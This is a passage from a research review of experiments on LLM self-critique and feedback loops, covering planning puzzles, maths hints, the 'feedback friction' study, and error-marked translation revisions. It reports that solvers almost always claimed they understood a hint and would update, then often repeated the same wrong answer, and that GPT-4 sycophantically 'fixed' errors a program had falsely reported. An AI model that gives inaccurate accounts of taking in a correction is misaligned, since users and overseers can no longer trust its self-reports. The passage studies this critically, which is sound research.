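With the original prompt, self-critique helped only on Blocksworld. Even there, GPT-4 was much better at judging whether a plan was valid than at identifying what was wrong with it. Of 40 plans it had written that contained an impossible move, it called 25 invalid, but it never correctly named both the first impossible move and the condition that made it impossible.

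Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had reported the same rise from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. That figure overstates how readily it approved wrong plans in general, because the loop stopped at the first approval, so most final plans were approved ones.

### The argument that the critique doesn't matter

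Stechly and colleagues argue that the gains came from giving GPT-4 many guesses and using a program to identify the right one. On three tasks, more detailed feedback worked no better than a bare verdict, which suggests that GPT-4 wasn't learning from the explanations. Nor did it seem to learn from its failed attempts, since 15 guesses made without seeing them did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is best seen as a generator of ideas.

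Blind tries also cost less per call, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure, so the same budget covers more of them. With 150 tries, GPT-4 solved 70% of the Game of 24 problems, compared with 74% for the search over partial solutions mentioned earlier, at about the same cost. That search relied on GPT-4's own judgement of the partial solutions, while the program checked the answers from the blind tries.

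Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that checking an answer may be no easier for a language model than finding one, because the model retrieves plausible text instead of working through the problem. Hopes for self-critique rest on the assumption that checking is easier, which is true of many problems for an algorithm that works through them. He also warns that a person who knows the answer can keep prompting a model until it gives that answer, and then credit the model with the reasoning.

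The 2023 colouring experiment is the best evidence that the critique's content is irrelevant. Accuracy was close to 40% with every level of feedback from the program, and also with 15 independent tries. It was 40% even when GPT-4 wrote its own critiques, which were full of errors, and the program only decided when to stop.

GPT-4 did respond to the feedback, though. When the program named one wrong edge, GPT-4 gave the edge's two ends different colours 94% of the time. In another test, Stechly and colleagues had the program report an error on an edge that was already correct, and GPT-4 again made a change that addressed the reported error 94% of the time. It followed the feedback without checking whether the error was real or whether the change broke the rule elsewhere.

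With 100 problems per task, these comparisons can't rule out smaller effects. The standard error of a difference between two feedback levels is about seven points on the Game of 24 and graph colouring, so a true gain of ten points from detailed feedback could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The exception

In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, a difference of more than four standard errors. The same feedback also beat 25 blind tries, which reached 72%, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The last ten of those tries had added only four points, so somewhat more tries would probably not have closed the gap. Stechly and colleagues write that there was "very little difference" between the feedback levels, which is true of the other three tasks but not of Blocksworld.

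The 2023 Blocksworld experiment pointed in the same direction. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems with verdicts only and 43 of 50 with either level of detail. Valmeekam and colleagues called the effect of detail minimal. A difference of six problems in 50 could well be chance, but it is also consistent with a moderate benefit. GPT-4 also needed fewer rounds with more detail, averaging 4.2 when it saw the first error and 5.4 when it saw only verdicts.

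Sampling settings may have made the bare verdict look worse than it was. In the 2023 experiments, the feedback loops used temperature 0, which makes a model likely to repeat itself, while the blind tries for colouring used temperature 1. If the 2024 loops used the same settings, that could explain why verdicts alone scored lower in Blocksworld than blind tries did (60% against 68%), but not why first-error feedback beat the blind tries.

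No experiment has isolated why Blocksworld is different, but one likely factor is how easily the repair can be inferred from the message. In a published example, VAL reports that step 7 tries to pick up the red block when it isn't clear, so the obvious fix is to move whatever is on top of it first. In the Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 18 doesn't show which number or operation to change. In graph colouring, the message shows where to make a change, but the new colour may clash with another neighbour.

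The model must also interpret the task well enough to act on the message. VAL's error messages for Mystery Blocksworld have the same logical content as those for ordinary Blocksworld, but the extra detail didn't help GPT-4 there. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the same group had already found that feedback from a verifier helped in common-sense domains. The unfamiliar words may have made the messages hard to use, or GPT-4 may have been too weak at the disguised task for any message to help.

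A later experiment supports the first factor. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, gave two small models up to four calls to complete each of 50 text-adventure games. Feedback that showed where an action had failed and what value the program had found there worked hardly better than the raw error message. When the feedback also listed the permitted alternatives, success rose by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other. Part of the gain probably came from being given some of the answer, since the list narrows down the next move.

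### Tests with newer models

The original problems soon became too easy. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested OpenAI's first reasoning models. In a single pass, o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised versions, and o1-mini solved 96% of a larger set of graph colouring problems. These results weaken the claim that language models can't plan, though *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 still invents edges when colouring graphs.

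The group then tested the models on harder problems, in a loop with a program that gave feedback. They didn't run blind tries for comparison, but the retry formula gives an upper limit on how well blind tries could do. Blind tries would reach this limit only if all the problems were equally difficult. The last column shows the limit for o1-preview, allowing one more try than the reported number of rounds.

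| Problems | First answer | With feedback | Rounds | Most that blind tries could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 88% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 66% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 64% | 94% | 10 | 100% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | 69% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 18% |

On Blocksworld, o1-preview would have needed a first-try success rate of about 40% to reach 98.2% by blind tries, far above the 23.6% measured on 110 problems. Something in the loop must have helped beyond the extra tries, although the experiment can't show whether it was the explanations, the verdicts or the record of failed plans. The other gains fall below the ceiling for blind tries, so extra tries could in principle account for them. But travel and trip planning come so close to it that blind tries would match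 them only if the problems were almost equally difficult. The smaller o1-mini exceeded its ceiling on hard Blocksworld and travel planning, but it got only one first answer right on the former and three on the latter, too few for a reliable ceiling.

A cheaper model that makes many attempts can also compete with a more expensive model that answers once. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini scored 94% in a single pass for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, with a verifier and up to 50 rounds, scored 97% for $2.48.

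Other studies test detailed program feedback but don't compare it with feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), detailed feedback raised the share of workable Blocksworld plans from 55.0% to 69.5% for GPT-4o and from 94% to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. In *MathConstruct* (2025), it raised o3-mini's accuracy on problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties from 60.5% to 66.9%. Neither study separates the effect of the detail from the effect of extra attempts.

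*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) compares full feedback with feedback that only reports that an error occurred, in planning for systems that control physical equipment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 76.4% of the time with full feedback and 65.0% without the detail. Both versions sent the feedback to the same stages of the system, so the 11-point difference is evidence that the detail helped.

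The wording of a retry message can matter even when the message gives no detail about the error. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a Qwen model retried 167 problems in formal theorem proving, where software checks each proof. It solved 46 after a failure notice alone, 45 after an instruction alone and 33 after both together. Comparing an explanation with a single wording of "your answer is wrong" is therefore an unreliable way to measure what the explanation adds.

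### Self-critique with a better check

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind revisited the claim that models can't judge their own plans. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro check each action in turn by looking up its conditions, deciding whether they held, and writing down the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it tried again with its earlier plans and critiques in its context, for up to ten rounds.

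| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Self-critique with five votes | Verdicts from a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The five votes decide whether a plan is correct, so they improve the checking rather than choose among plans. With this voting, Gemini's own checks were almost as useful as the program's. Bohnet and colleagues didn't compare the method with voting among plans, but that kind of voting had added only two points for GPT-4.

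The gain seems to depend on the specific checking procedure. On somewhat larger Blocksworld problems, self-critique with the full instructions raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Without the rules of the task and the numbered steps for checking an action, accuracy reached 64.0%. With only a general request to verify the plan by reasoning through it, accuracy was 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for that run's first answers. The large gain on the satisfiability puzzles described earlier also came with explicit instructions for checking.

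Bohnet and colleagues also tried Gemini with the critique prompts from the 2024 GPT-4 study. With problems in ordinary English, self-critique raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% with step-by-step reasoning. With problems in a formal planning language, self-critique with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0%. Gemini's measured ability to correct its plans therefore depended on how the researchers presented the problem and asked for the check.

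## Hints written with the answer key in hand

A program such as VAL can explain an error only in a task with formal rules. Most maths and science questions have no such program, and people had to write the explanations that helped ChatGPT with GSM8K. A language model that has seen the correct solution can write them more cheaply. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such hints improve a model's answers. The hints led to many more right answers than bare verdicts did, but models kept failing on some problems even after ten good hints, which Jiang and colleagues call feedback friction. Their results don't show how many of these failures come from ignoring a hint and how many from being unable to carry it out.

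### Ten retries on the wrong answers

The loop has four steps:

1. The solver answers the question.
2. A program compares the answer with the key. If it is right, the loop ends.
3. If it is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to ten retries.

As in other revision loops that use an oracle label, accuracy cannot fall, so the results don't show how the same hints would affect answers that were already right.

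Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

- a verdict, "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again.";
- a hint from the solver itself, which sees the correct answer while writing it, and the full solution if the benchmark has one;
- a hint from GPT-4.1 mini, which sees the same material.

When the solver writes its own hint, it sees the correct answer while writing the hint but not when it tries the problem again. This tests whether the model can turn a known answer into useful advice. It is not intrinsic self-correction, because the model doesn't have to find the error unaided, which is harder.

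The prompt forbids the hint writer to reveal the answer. If the final answer still appears in the hint, a program replaces it with the word "masked" but leaves the solution steps in. In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then loses 2 more. The solver correctly finds that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts 2 from 58. The hint is to "subtract 2 from 35, not 58", so the solver only has to do the subtraction. On multiple-choice questions, the program masks the letter of the right option, but only the prompt's instructions guard against revealing the option's content.

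### Hints compared with verdicts

Jiang and colleagues compared the three kinds of feedback only on Llama models because of the cost. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 (73.3%) with GPT-4.1 mini's hints and 14 with verdicts. On 198 GPQA science questions, it solved 191 (96.5%) with hints and 170 with verdicts, leaving 7 unsolved with hints compared with 28.

| Solver | Gain over verdicts, AIME 2024 | Gain over verdicts, GPQA |
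|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 points (8 problems) | 6.6 points (13 questions) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 points (10 problems) | 13.1 points (26 questions) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 points (8 problems) | 10.6 points (21 questions) |

All three models gained at least eight problems, though on one small test that gain would be weak evidence if only one model had shown it. The solvers' own hints generally produced results between the other two, so hint quality mattered as well as access to the key.

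But the verdict condition is a weak baseline. The Llama models retried at temperature 0, where models tend to repeat themselves. The prompt changes each round as the history grows, but a series of identical verdicts gives the model little information that would change its answer. Jiang and colleagues didn't test ten fresh attempts at a higher temperature, which might have solved more problems. Part of the hints' advantage may come from getting the model to change an answer it would otherwise repeat.

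The models made little use of the verdicts on GPQA. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, but Maverick still missed 28 questions after eleven attempts. On other multiple-choice sets, Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even after being told repeatedly that these were wrong. Systematic elimination therefore can't explain the gains on multiple-choice questions, though a hint that stops a model from repeating itself could still help it guess the right option.

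### The level that models should have reached

With GPT-4.1 mini's hints, accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off for all five solvers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Jiang and colleagues compare the final scores with a *target accuracy*, the score an ideal model would get by making full use of every good hint. They don't explain how they calculate this target, but they lower it where the hints were poor, so it presumably counts every question as solvable unless the feedback was faulty or the question had some other defect.

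Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME, or roughly five to seven problems. On GPQA the gap was 3 to 8 points.

This target makes the strong assumption that a model can carry out any step a good hint describes. Both Claude models finished with nearly perfect scores on ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% after ten retries when the numbers were in base 16, where the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15.

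The base-16 hints were allowed to reveal more. For ordinary multiplication, the program masked the partial products as well as the final answer, so that the solver couldn't just add them up. For base 16, it masked only the final sum. A hint that included the partial products would have left the solver only the addition, but a model that can't reliably add in base 16 would still make mistakes, even if it followed the hint closely. GPT-4.1 mini also made mistakes in base 16, which lowered the target, but the solvers fell short of the lower target too.

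### Ignoring a hint or failing to carry it out

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the full record of Claude's failed attempts and classify why each problem stayed unsolved. The table gives the share of remaining failures in which the feedback was good but the solver did not use it properly.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
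| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

(TriviaQA asks short factual questions, and MMLU Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects.)

Faulty hints accounted for most of the other failures, up to 30.8% on MMLU Pro. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors per task, and o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time. The percentages for AIME and GPQA are based on few problems, though. For instance, six failures of one kind and one of another would give a split of 85.7% to 14.3%.

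The main category, which Jiang and colleagues call feedback resistance, is harder to interpret. The name suggests that the model sticks to its own view, but a model that accepts a hint and then can't do the mathematics also fails to use good feedback. The instructions to o4-mini included a separate category for problems beyond the solver's ability. The published results have only three categories, and it isn't clear where those cases went.

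One published example could be either kind of failure. The task is to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre, O, than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout treated the region closest to O as a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The hint was that the region's edges are generally slanted lines, halfway between O and each corner. When asked whether it had updated its understanding, Scout said it had and described the slanted edges correctly. In its next attempt, it used a square and answered 1/4 again.

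The right answer is 1/2. Cutting the rectangle into quarters puts O and one corner of the original rectangle at opposite corners of each quarter, and the slanted line between them divides that quarter in half. The hint identified the false assumption but did not supply this argument. Scout may have gone back to its old idea because it couldn't find a way to calculate the new area.

Scout's agreement was typical. Across all models and tasks, solvers answered more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time that they would update their beliefs. A model's report that it has accepted a correction is therefore poor evidence that its next answer will be different.

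### Remedies and possible causes

Jiang and colleagues first tried to make the retries more varied by raising the temperature by 0.15 each round. This barely helped Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Their answers became more varied, but often still didn't include the right one.

A second remedy also blocked repeated answers. In each round, the solver wrote 25 answers, a program removed those that had already failed, and one of the rest became the new attempt. If all 25 had failed before, the program picked one of them anyway. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks they tested, but still fell short of the target. On GPQA, the method enforces the elimination that models don't do by themselves. A four-option question can stay unsolved only if the right option is missing from the samples in some rounds, which suggests that the models kept some wrong choices with near certainty. (Training the solver to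 use feedback is another possible remedy, which Jiang and colleagues left to future work.)

Confidence is the one cause for which they report positive evidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 0.7, with the earlier answer and the feedback in the prompt, and grouped the samples by final answer. If group *i* has probability *P*ᵢ, the *semantic entropy* is

*H* = −Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

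Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. Ten rounds of feedback corrected almost none of the wrong answers where entropy was lowest, but 40% to 80% where it was higher.

This result is partly circular. If a model has read the hint and still gives the same wrong answer in nearly all of 50 samples, it will probably give that answer in the next round too. Measuring confidence before any feedback would better test whether it causes resistance. Jiang and colleagues report such a measure in an appendix, based on the probability of the words in the first answer, but it predicted improvement poorly.

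They found no support for three other explanations:

- **Unfamiliar facts.** Llama 3.3's results on questions about people and things did not consistently depend on how often the relevant Wikipedia pages were viewed.
- **Longer reasoning.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started with 0.9% right on the former and 2.2% on the latter.
- **Particular questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions.

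The last of these conclusions is poorly supported. On MATH-500, at least one model failed on 64 problems and all three failed on nine, an overlap that Jiang and colleagues consider low. But the published counts imply that each model failed on only about 33 of the 500 problems on average. If the failures were independent, the expected number shared by all three would be at most 0.14. The actual number is far higher, so some problems must be hard for all three models to repair. Multiplication was the only task where the overlap, a single problem, was about what chance would produce.

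Another possible cause is that wrong answers left in the prompt anchor the next attempt. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports better results when the feedback edits the model's answer directly than when it is added as a new message below the answer, even when the feedback identifies an error without correcting it. Jiang and colleagues found little difference between a single long prompt and a dialogue, but both formats kept every failed answer.

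### How much fresh attempts could explain

The design's main weakness is that it has no condition with independent retries, but an appendix to the study has enough data for a rough estimate of their effect. Llama 3.3 answered each question 100 times without feedback, and Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions by how often it was right. The table covers the hardest group, where at most 10% of those answers were right. The last column gives the retry formula's result for eleven attempts, using the first-answer accuracy as the chance of success on each.

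| Benchmark | Questions | Right at first | Right after feedback | Estimate for 11 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% | 37% |
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% | 32% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% | 63% |

Even if every question had the highest success rate in its group, 10%, eleven fresh attempts would solve only 69%. On MMLU Pro, fresh attempts might therefore come close to the result with feedback. On GPQA, being able to rule out options complicates the comparison. TriviaQA has no options to rule out, and feedback there led to about twice as many correct answers as the estimate, so it must have supplied useful information. It is less clear that the feedback corrected any reasoning, because a trivia question has few steps to get wrong and a hint can hardly help without narrowing down the answer.

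### Asking questions compared with regenerating

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) made a more direct comparison with plain regeneration, but without an answer key. A student model pauses while solving a maths problem and asks a question about one of its steps. A teacher replies, and the student uses the reply to rewrite the step. In most of the experiments, the teacher was the same model with the same information, so any benefit had to come from the questioning.

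The researchers also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the student's internal activations whether its final answer would be right. They used this prediction to decide when the student should ask for help. In the adaptive version, the student asked only if a separate model that scores reasoning steps also gave the step a low score.

The researchers then compared answers the student generated with questions to answers it generated without them. The table divides the problems by whether a vote over the original answers was right. The changes in accuracy are weighted averages of the published results, in percentage points.

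| When the student asked | Change where the vote was wrong | Change where the vote was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, when the probe predicted trouble | +7.4 | −7.4 | +0.22 |
| Regular intervals, when the probe predicted trouble | +7.6 | −5.1 | −1.31 |
| Regular intervals, always | +6.9 | −2.3 | −0.35 |

The overall change is close to zero or negative. It is a better measure than the change among the wrong answers alone, which is what Jiang and colleagues looked at. The wrong answers show a gain in every row, but plain regeneration would also produce this pattern, since some of the votes were right or wrong only by luck.

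The adaptive version did find likely errors. About 51% of the problems where it intervened had a wrong vote, compared with 21% when the student always asked. But there was no net improvement, because the questions also turned some right answers into wrong ones. They also required more computation. On MATH-500, Qwen3 14B without thinking mode used nearly five times as many tokens when it asked at regular intervals, and scored 87.8%, compared with 88.5% without questions.

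Many of the questions were of little use. Some invited the student to imagine a different problem, such as one with a different number of junior programmers or a second kind of mutant invertebrate. The teacher's replies contained an explicit correction only 3.3% of the time on MATH-500 with thinking mode on and 5.7% with it off. When Luo and colleagues gave their smallest student a stronger teacher, it did slightly better than when it taught itself if the timing was adaptive, but worse if questions came at regular intervals. The study is therefore evidence that prompting a model to question itself adds little to regeneration. It bears only indirectly on whether models resist correct hints.

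Models can also change their answers just because they receive feedback, regardless of its content. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students who hold a misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their answers barely more than feedback about a different one, or feedback with no specific content. Models that could already solve the problem dropped the role and solved it again. Models may respond differently when their errors are real, but a hint about a mistake the model hadn't made would have been a useful control for Jiang and colleagues as well.

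### What a good teacher adds

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, included the control that the Feedback Friction experiments lacked. They gave thirteen open models up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping at the first right answer. In one condition, the student saw its previous attempt but received no feedback. In another, it wrote its own feedback, and in a third, a teacher model without the answer key wrote the feedback. Students answered at temperature 0.7, which avoids most of the repetition that temperature 0 encourages.

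| Benchmark | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher | Gain without feedback, as a share of the gain with the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% | 56% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% | 51% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% | 50% |

So retries alone gave about half the gain that students made with their best teacher. The other half probably overstates what feedback adds, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, the teacher also saw a program's report on the failed attempt. On Omni-MATH, the cleaner case, the best teacher still raised scores 16.6 points above those from unguided retries.

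Two other studies found a similar mixture. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) attributes 47.7% of changes from wrong to right answers to the feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised responses containing planted faults, once with feedback on the fault and once without. Feedback raised the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. It helped the large model less because that model could find most of the faults by itself.

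Cupiał and colleagues also had every model teach every other. The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher only 1% to 12%. They conclude that a student's ability to use feedback is the main bottleneck, which fits the idea of feedback friction. But these gains include what each student would have achieved by retrying alone, so part of the variation reflects how often a model succeeds on a second or third attempt. Models that solve more problems on the first attempt don't necessarily gain more. For example, gpt-oss-120b started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four benchmarks, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead.

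Including more failed attempts in the prompt generally did not hurt accuracy. The Gemma 4 models' accuracy on Omni-MATH, averaged over the ten attempts, was 9.4 points higher with five past rounds in the prompt than with one. The teacher also saw the longer history and may have used it to spot repeated mistakes, so old answers could still anchor the student.

Giving the teacher the answer key made a large difference on only one benchmark, Linguini, where it raised the Gemma models' final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3%. On ARC-AGI-1, their accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.8%. On Omni-MATH, the answer added 4.7 points to the average over ten attempts, and the full solution added no more than the answer did. The key seems to help mainly when the teacher couldn't have worked out the correction without it.

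Some of the teachers' help may have consisted of leaked answers. A separate model judged that at most 5% of their messages on Omni-MATH and Linguini gave away information that made the problem trivial. But a student who fails every time receives nine messages, so at a rate of 5% per message, about 37% of such students would see at least one leak.

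## Code, translation and long answers

Translations, summaries and working programs vary in quality by degrees, whereas a maths answer is right or wrong. They usually have no answer key, and majority voting rarely works on free text, so researchers rely on human preferences, automatic quality scores or lists of requirements. Detailed feedback usually improves these answers more than a verdict or a request to improve, but much of that advantage can come from telling the model something about the task that the first prompt left out.

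### Self-Refine's gains outside maths

Self-Refine hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. On six other tasks, Madaan and colleagues reported much larger gains. Three of their results with GPT-4 are:

- **Dialogue replies:** from 25.4 to 74.6
- **Code readability:** from 27.4 to 56.2
- **Code optimisation:** from 27.3% to 36.0% of programs made faster

Only the last is a simple before-and-after measurement. The dialogue figures are the percentages of head-to-head comparisons won by the first and the refined replies, so they add up to 100. Two equally good replies would get 50 each. Human judges, who could also call a draw, preferred GPT-4's refined reply in 54% of cases and its first reply in 16%.

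The readability score is the share of variables with meaningful names, as counted by GPT-4. According to the paper's appendix, the loop started from existing competition code that was hard to read, rather than from a first attempt by the model. The gain therefore shows that GPT-4 can tidy up code, but not that criticism helps more than a single request to make the code readable.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether specific feedback mattered by replacing it with generic feedback and then with none. For a slow program, specific feedback might be to avoid repeated calculations in a loop, while the generic feedback was "Improve the efficiency of the code."

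| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on every task, but on two of them it beat generic feedback by only 15 of 1,000 programs and 6 of 250 acronyms, and either lead could be chance. A second code experiment compared feedback with no feedback and found a clearer difference. After two rounds, the model had sped up 15.6% of programs with feedback and 10.4% without it. This experiment did not test generic feedback.

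The largest difference is in sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion. In one example, GPT-4 turned "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" into a review that called the food atrocious. GPT-4's feedback described this review as already very negative but requested an even more negative one. The next version called the food "so abysmal, it was a nightmare to even taste it". The first rewrite had no error to correct. The feedback set a more extreme goal, and a judge comparing the two reviews for negativity would naturally prefer the second.

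### Requirements missing from the first prompt

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in constrained generation, where the model has to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0 to 67.0. But their first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include every concept, while the feedback step asked the model to find the missing ones. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment, then added the full requirement to the first prompt.

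| First prompt | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Full requirement stated | 81.8 | 75.1 |

The scores measure how many of the concepts the text covers. One call with the clearer prompt scored higher than seven calls with self-correction. Revising the better answers made them worse, presumably because some rewrites dropped concepts.

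Feedback can combine observations about one draft with instructions that apply to every draft. Someone can only point out "You left out the word *beach*" after the model has written a draft, but "Include every word on the list" belongs in the first prompt. If that instruction appears only in the feedback, researchers end up counting a better task description as a successful correction.

This also weakens Madaan and colleagues' comparison with repeated sampling. Human judges preferred one refined output to all four of ChatGPT's unrefined ones, which suggests that refinement did more than supply extra attempts. But four samples from an incomplete prompt all lack the same instruction, and they take fewer model calls than a full run of Self-Refine. The objection is weaker for dialogue, where the first prompt already listed the ten qualities that the feedback would score.

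### Marking errors in translations and summaries

A fairer test of whether detail helps applies every version of the feedback to the same texts. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) did this in *LLMRefine*, using an error detector they trained separately for each task. The detector reads the source and the model's output, then lists each error's location, type and severity. For example, it might mark a phrase in a translation as a major mistranslation.

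The detector started as Google's PaLM 2, the same model that wrote and revised the texts. Its training data included about 52,000 translations in which people had marked the errors, 17,872 annotated summaries and 2,853 annotated long answers. This training still makes the detector an outside signal, so the revisions are not intrinsic self-correction.

The table covers only texts in which the detector found an error. Under "Improve", the model received a request for a better version but no feedback. The verdict, the score and the marked errors come from the detector. The model revised each text once.

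| Task | First version | "Improve" | Verdict | Score | Marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| English to German, 2022 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| English to German, 2023 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Long answers | 17.6 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 26.1 |
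| Summaries | 25.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

(The translation scores come from MetricX, a trained quality metric. The others come from ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text.)

Feedback that marked errors gave the best result on every task. It beat a verdict by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in translation, but by 2.1 for summaries and 4.5 for long answers. In Chinese-to-English translation, the verdict did no better than a plain request to improve.

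Human ratings suggest that even the small differences in translation were noticeable. Professional bilingual annotators compared revisions of the 465 flagged German translations from 2022. They preferred the version based on marked errors in 34% of cases and the version based on a verdict in 18%, and had no preference in the rest.

Using the detector also kept the model from revising good translations. When the model had to improve all 2,037 German translations from 2022, the average score fell from 83.1 to 78.9. The flagged translations hardly changed, so the drop must have come from the other 1,572, which lost about 5.5 points on average. Asking a model to improve a good translation can therefore make it worse, just as a recheck prompt can spoil a correct maths answer.

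It is less clear how accurate the marks need to be. On Chinese to English, people had also marked only 30% of the characters that the detector marked, and the detector missed 69% of the characters that people had marked. Yet revisions based on human annotations scored only 0.3 points higher than revisions based on the detector. Marking roughly the right part of a sentence may be enough, or MetricX may not be sensitive enough to measure the benefit of better marks. In a separate test, adding the error's location to a bare verdict raised the Chinese-to-English score by 0.7 points, and adding the type and severity raised it further.

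Xu and colleagues also ran the loop for up to ten rounds, with the detector deciding whether to keep each revision. A revision that scores higher than the current text always replaces it. A worse one replaces it with probability

exp((*s*ₙₑ𝓌 − *s*ₒₗ𝒹) / (*nT*))

Here *s* is the detector's score, *n* is the maximum number of rounds, and *T* is a temperature that falls by 10% each round. The loop can therefore accept a worse version early on to avoid getting stuck, but becomes stricter later. Raters preferred its output 31% of the time, against 22% for a loop that kept only improvements. These gains come partly from using the detector to select among attempts, so the single-revision results are better evidence of how the model uses detailed feedback.

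### Missing information in long answers

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for answers of a paragraph or more. They paid experts in seven fields to mark errors in human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions from Reddit. The most serious weakness was missing information, so they trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label each sentence as complete or incomplete and explain what was missing. Another Llama 2 model used this feedback to revise the answers.

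They tested it on held-out questions from their own dataset (HaluQuestQA), on ASQA (the source of the long answers in LLMRefine) and on ELI5 (a larger collection of Reddit questions). The table shows the share of answers in which TIGERScore, a model trained to find errors, found an error.

| Answer | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
| Written afresh by Llama 2 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.6% |
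| Revised after "improve" | 1.3% | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| Revised after generic feedback | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Revised after sentence-level feedback | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Revised after expert feedback | 2.6% | – | – |

Sentence-level feedback did best on all three sets. On HaluQuestQA, generic feedback did no better than "improve", but on ASQA and ELI5 it provided more than half of the advantage that sentence-level feedback had over "improve". The generic message specified the kind of improvement to make: a more complete and accurate answer. On ELI5, this reduced the error rate by 4.0 points compared with "improve", and details about individual sentences reduced it by another 2.2. On ASQA, the reductions were 2.2 and 2.0 points.

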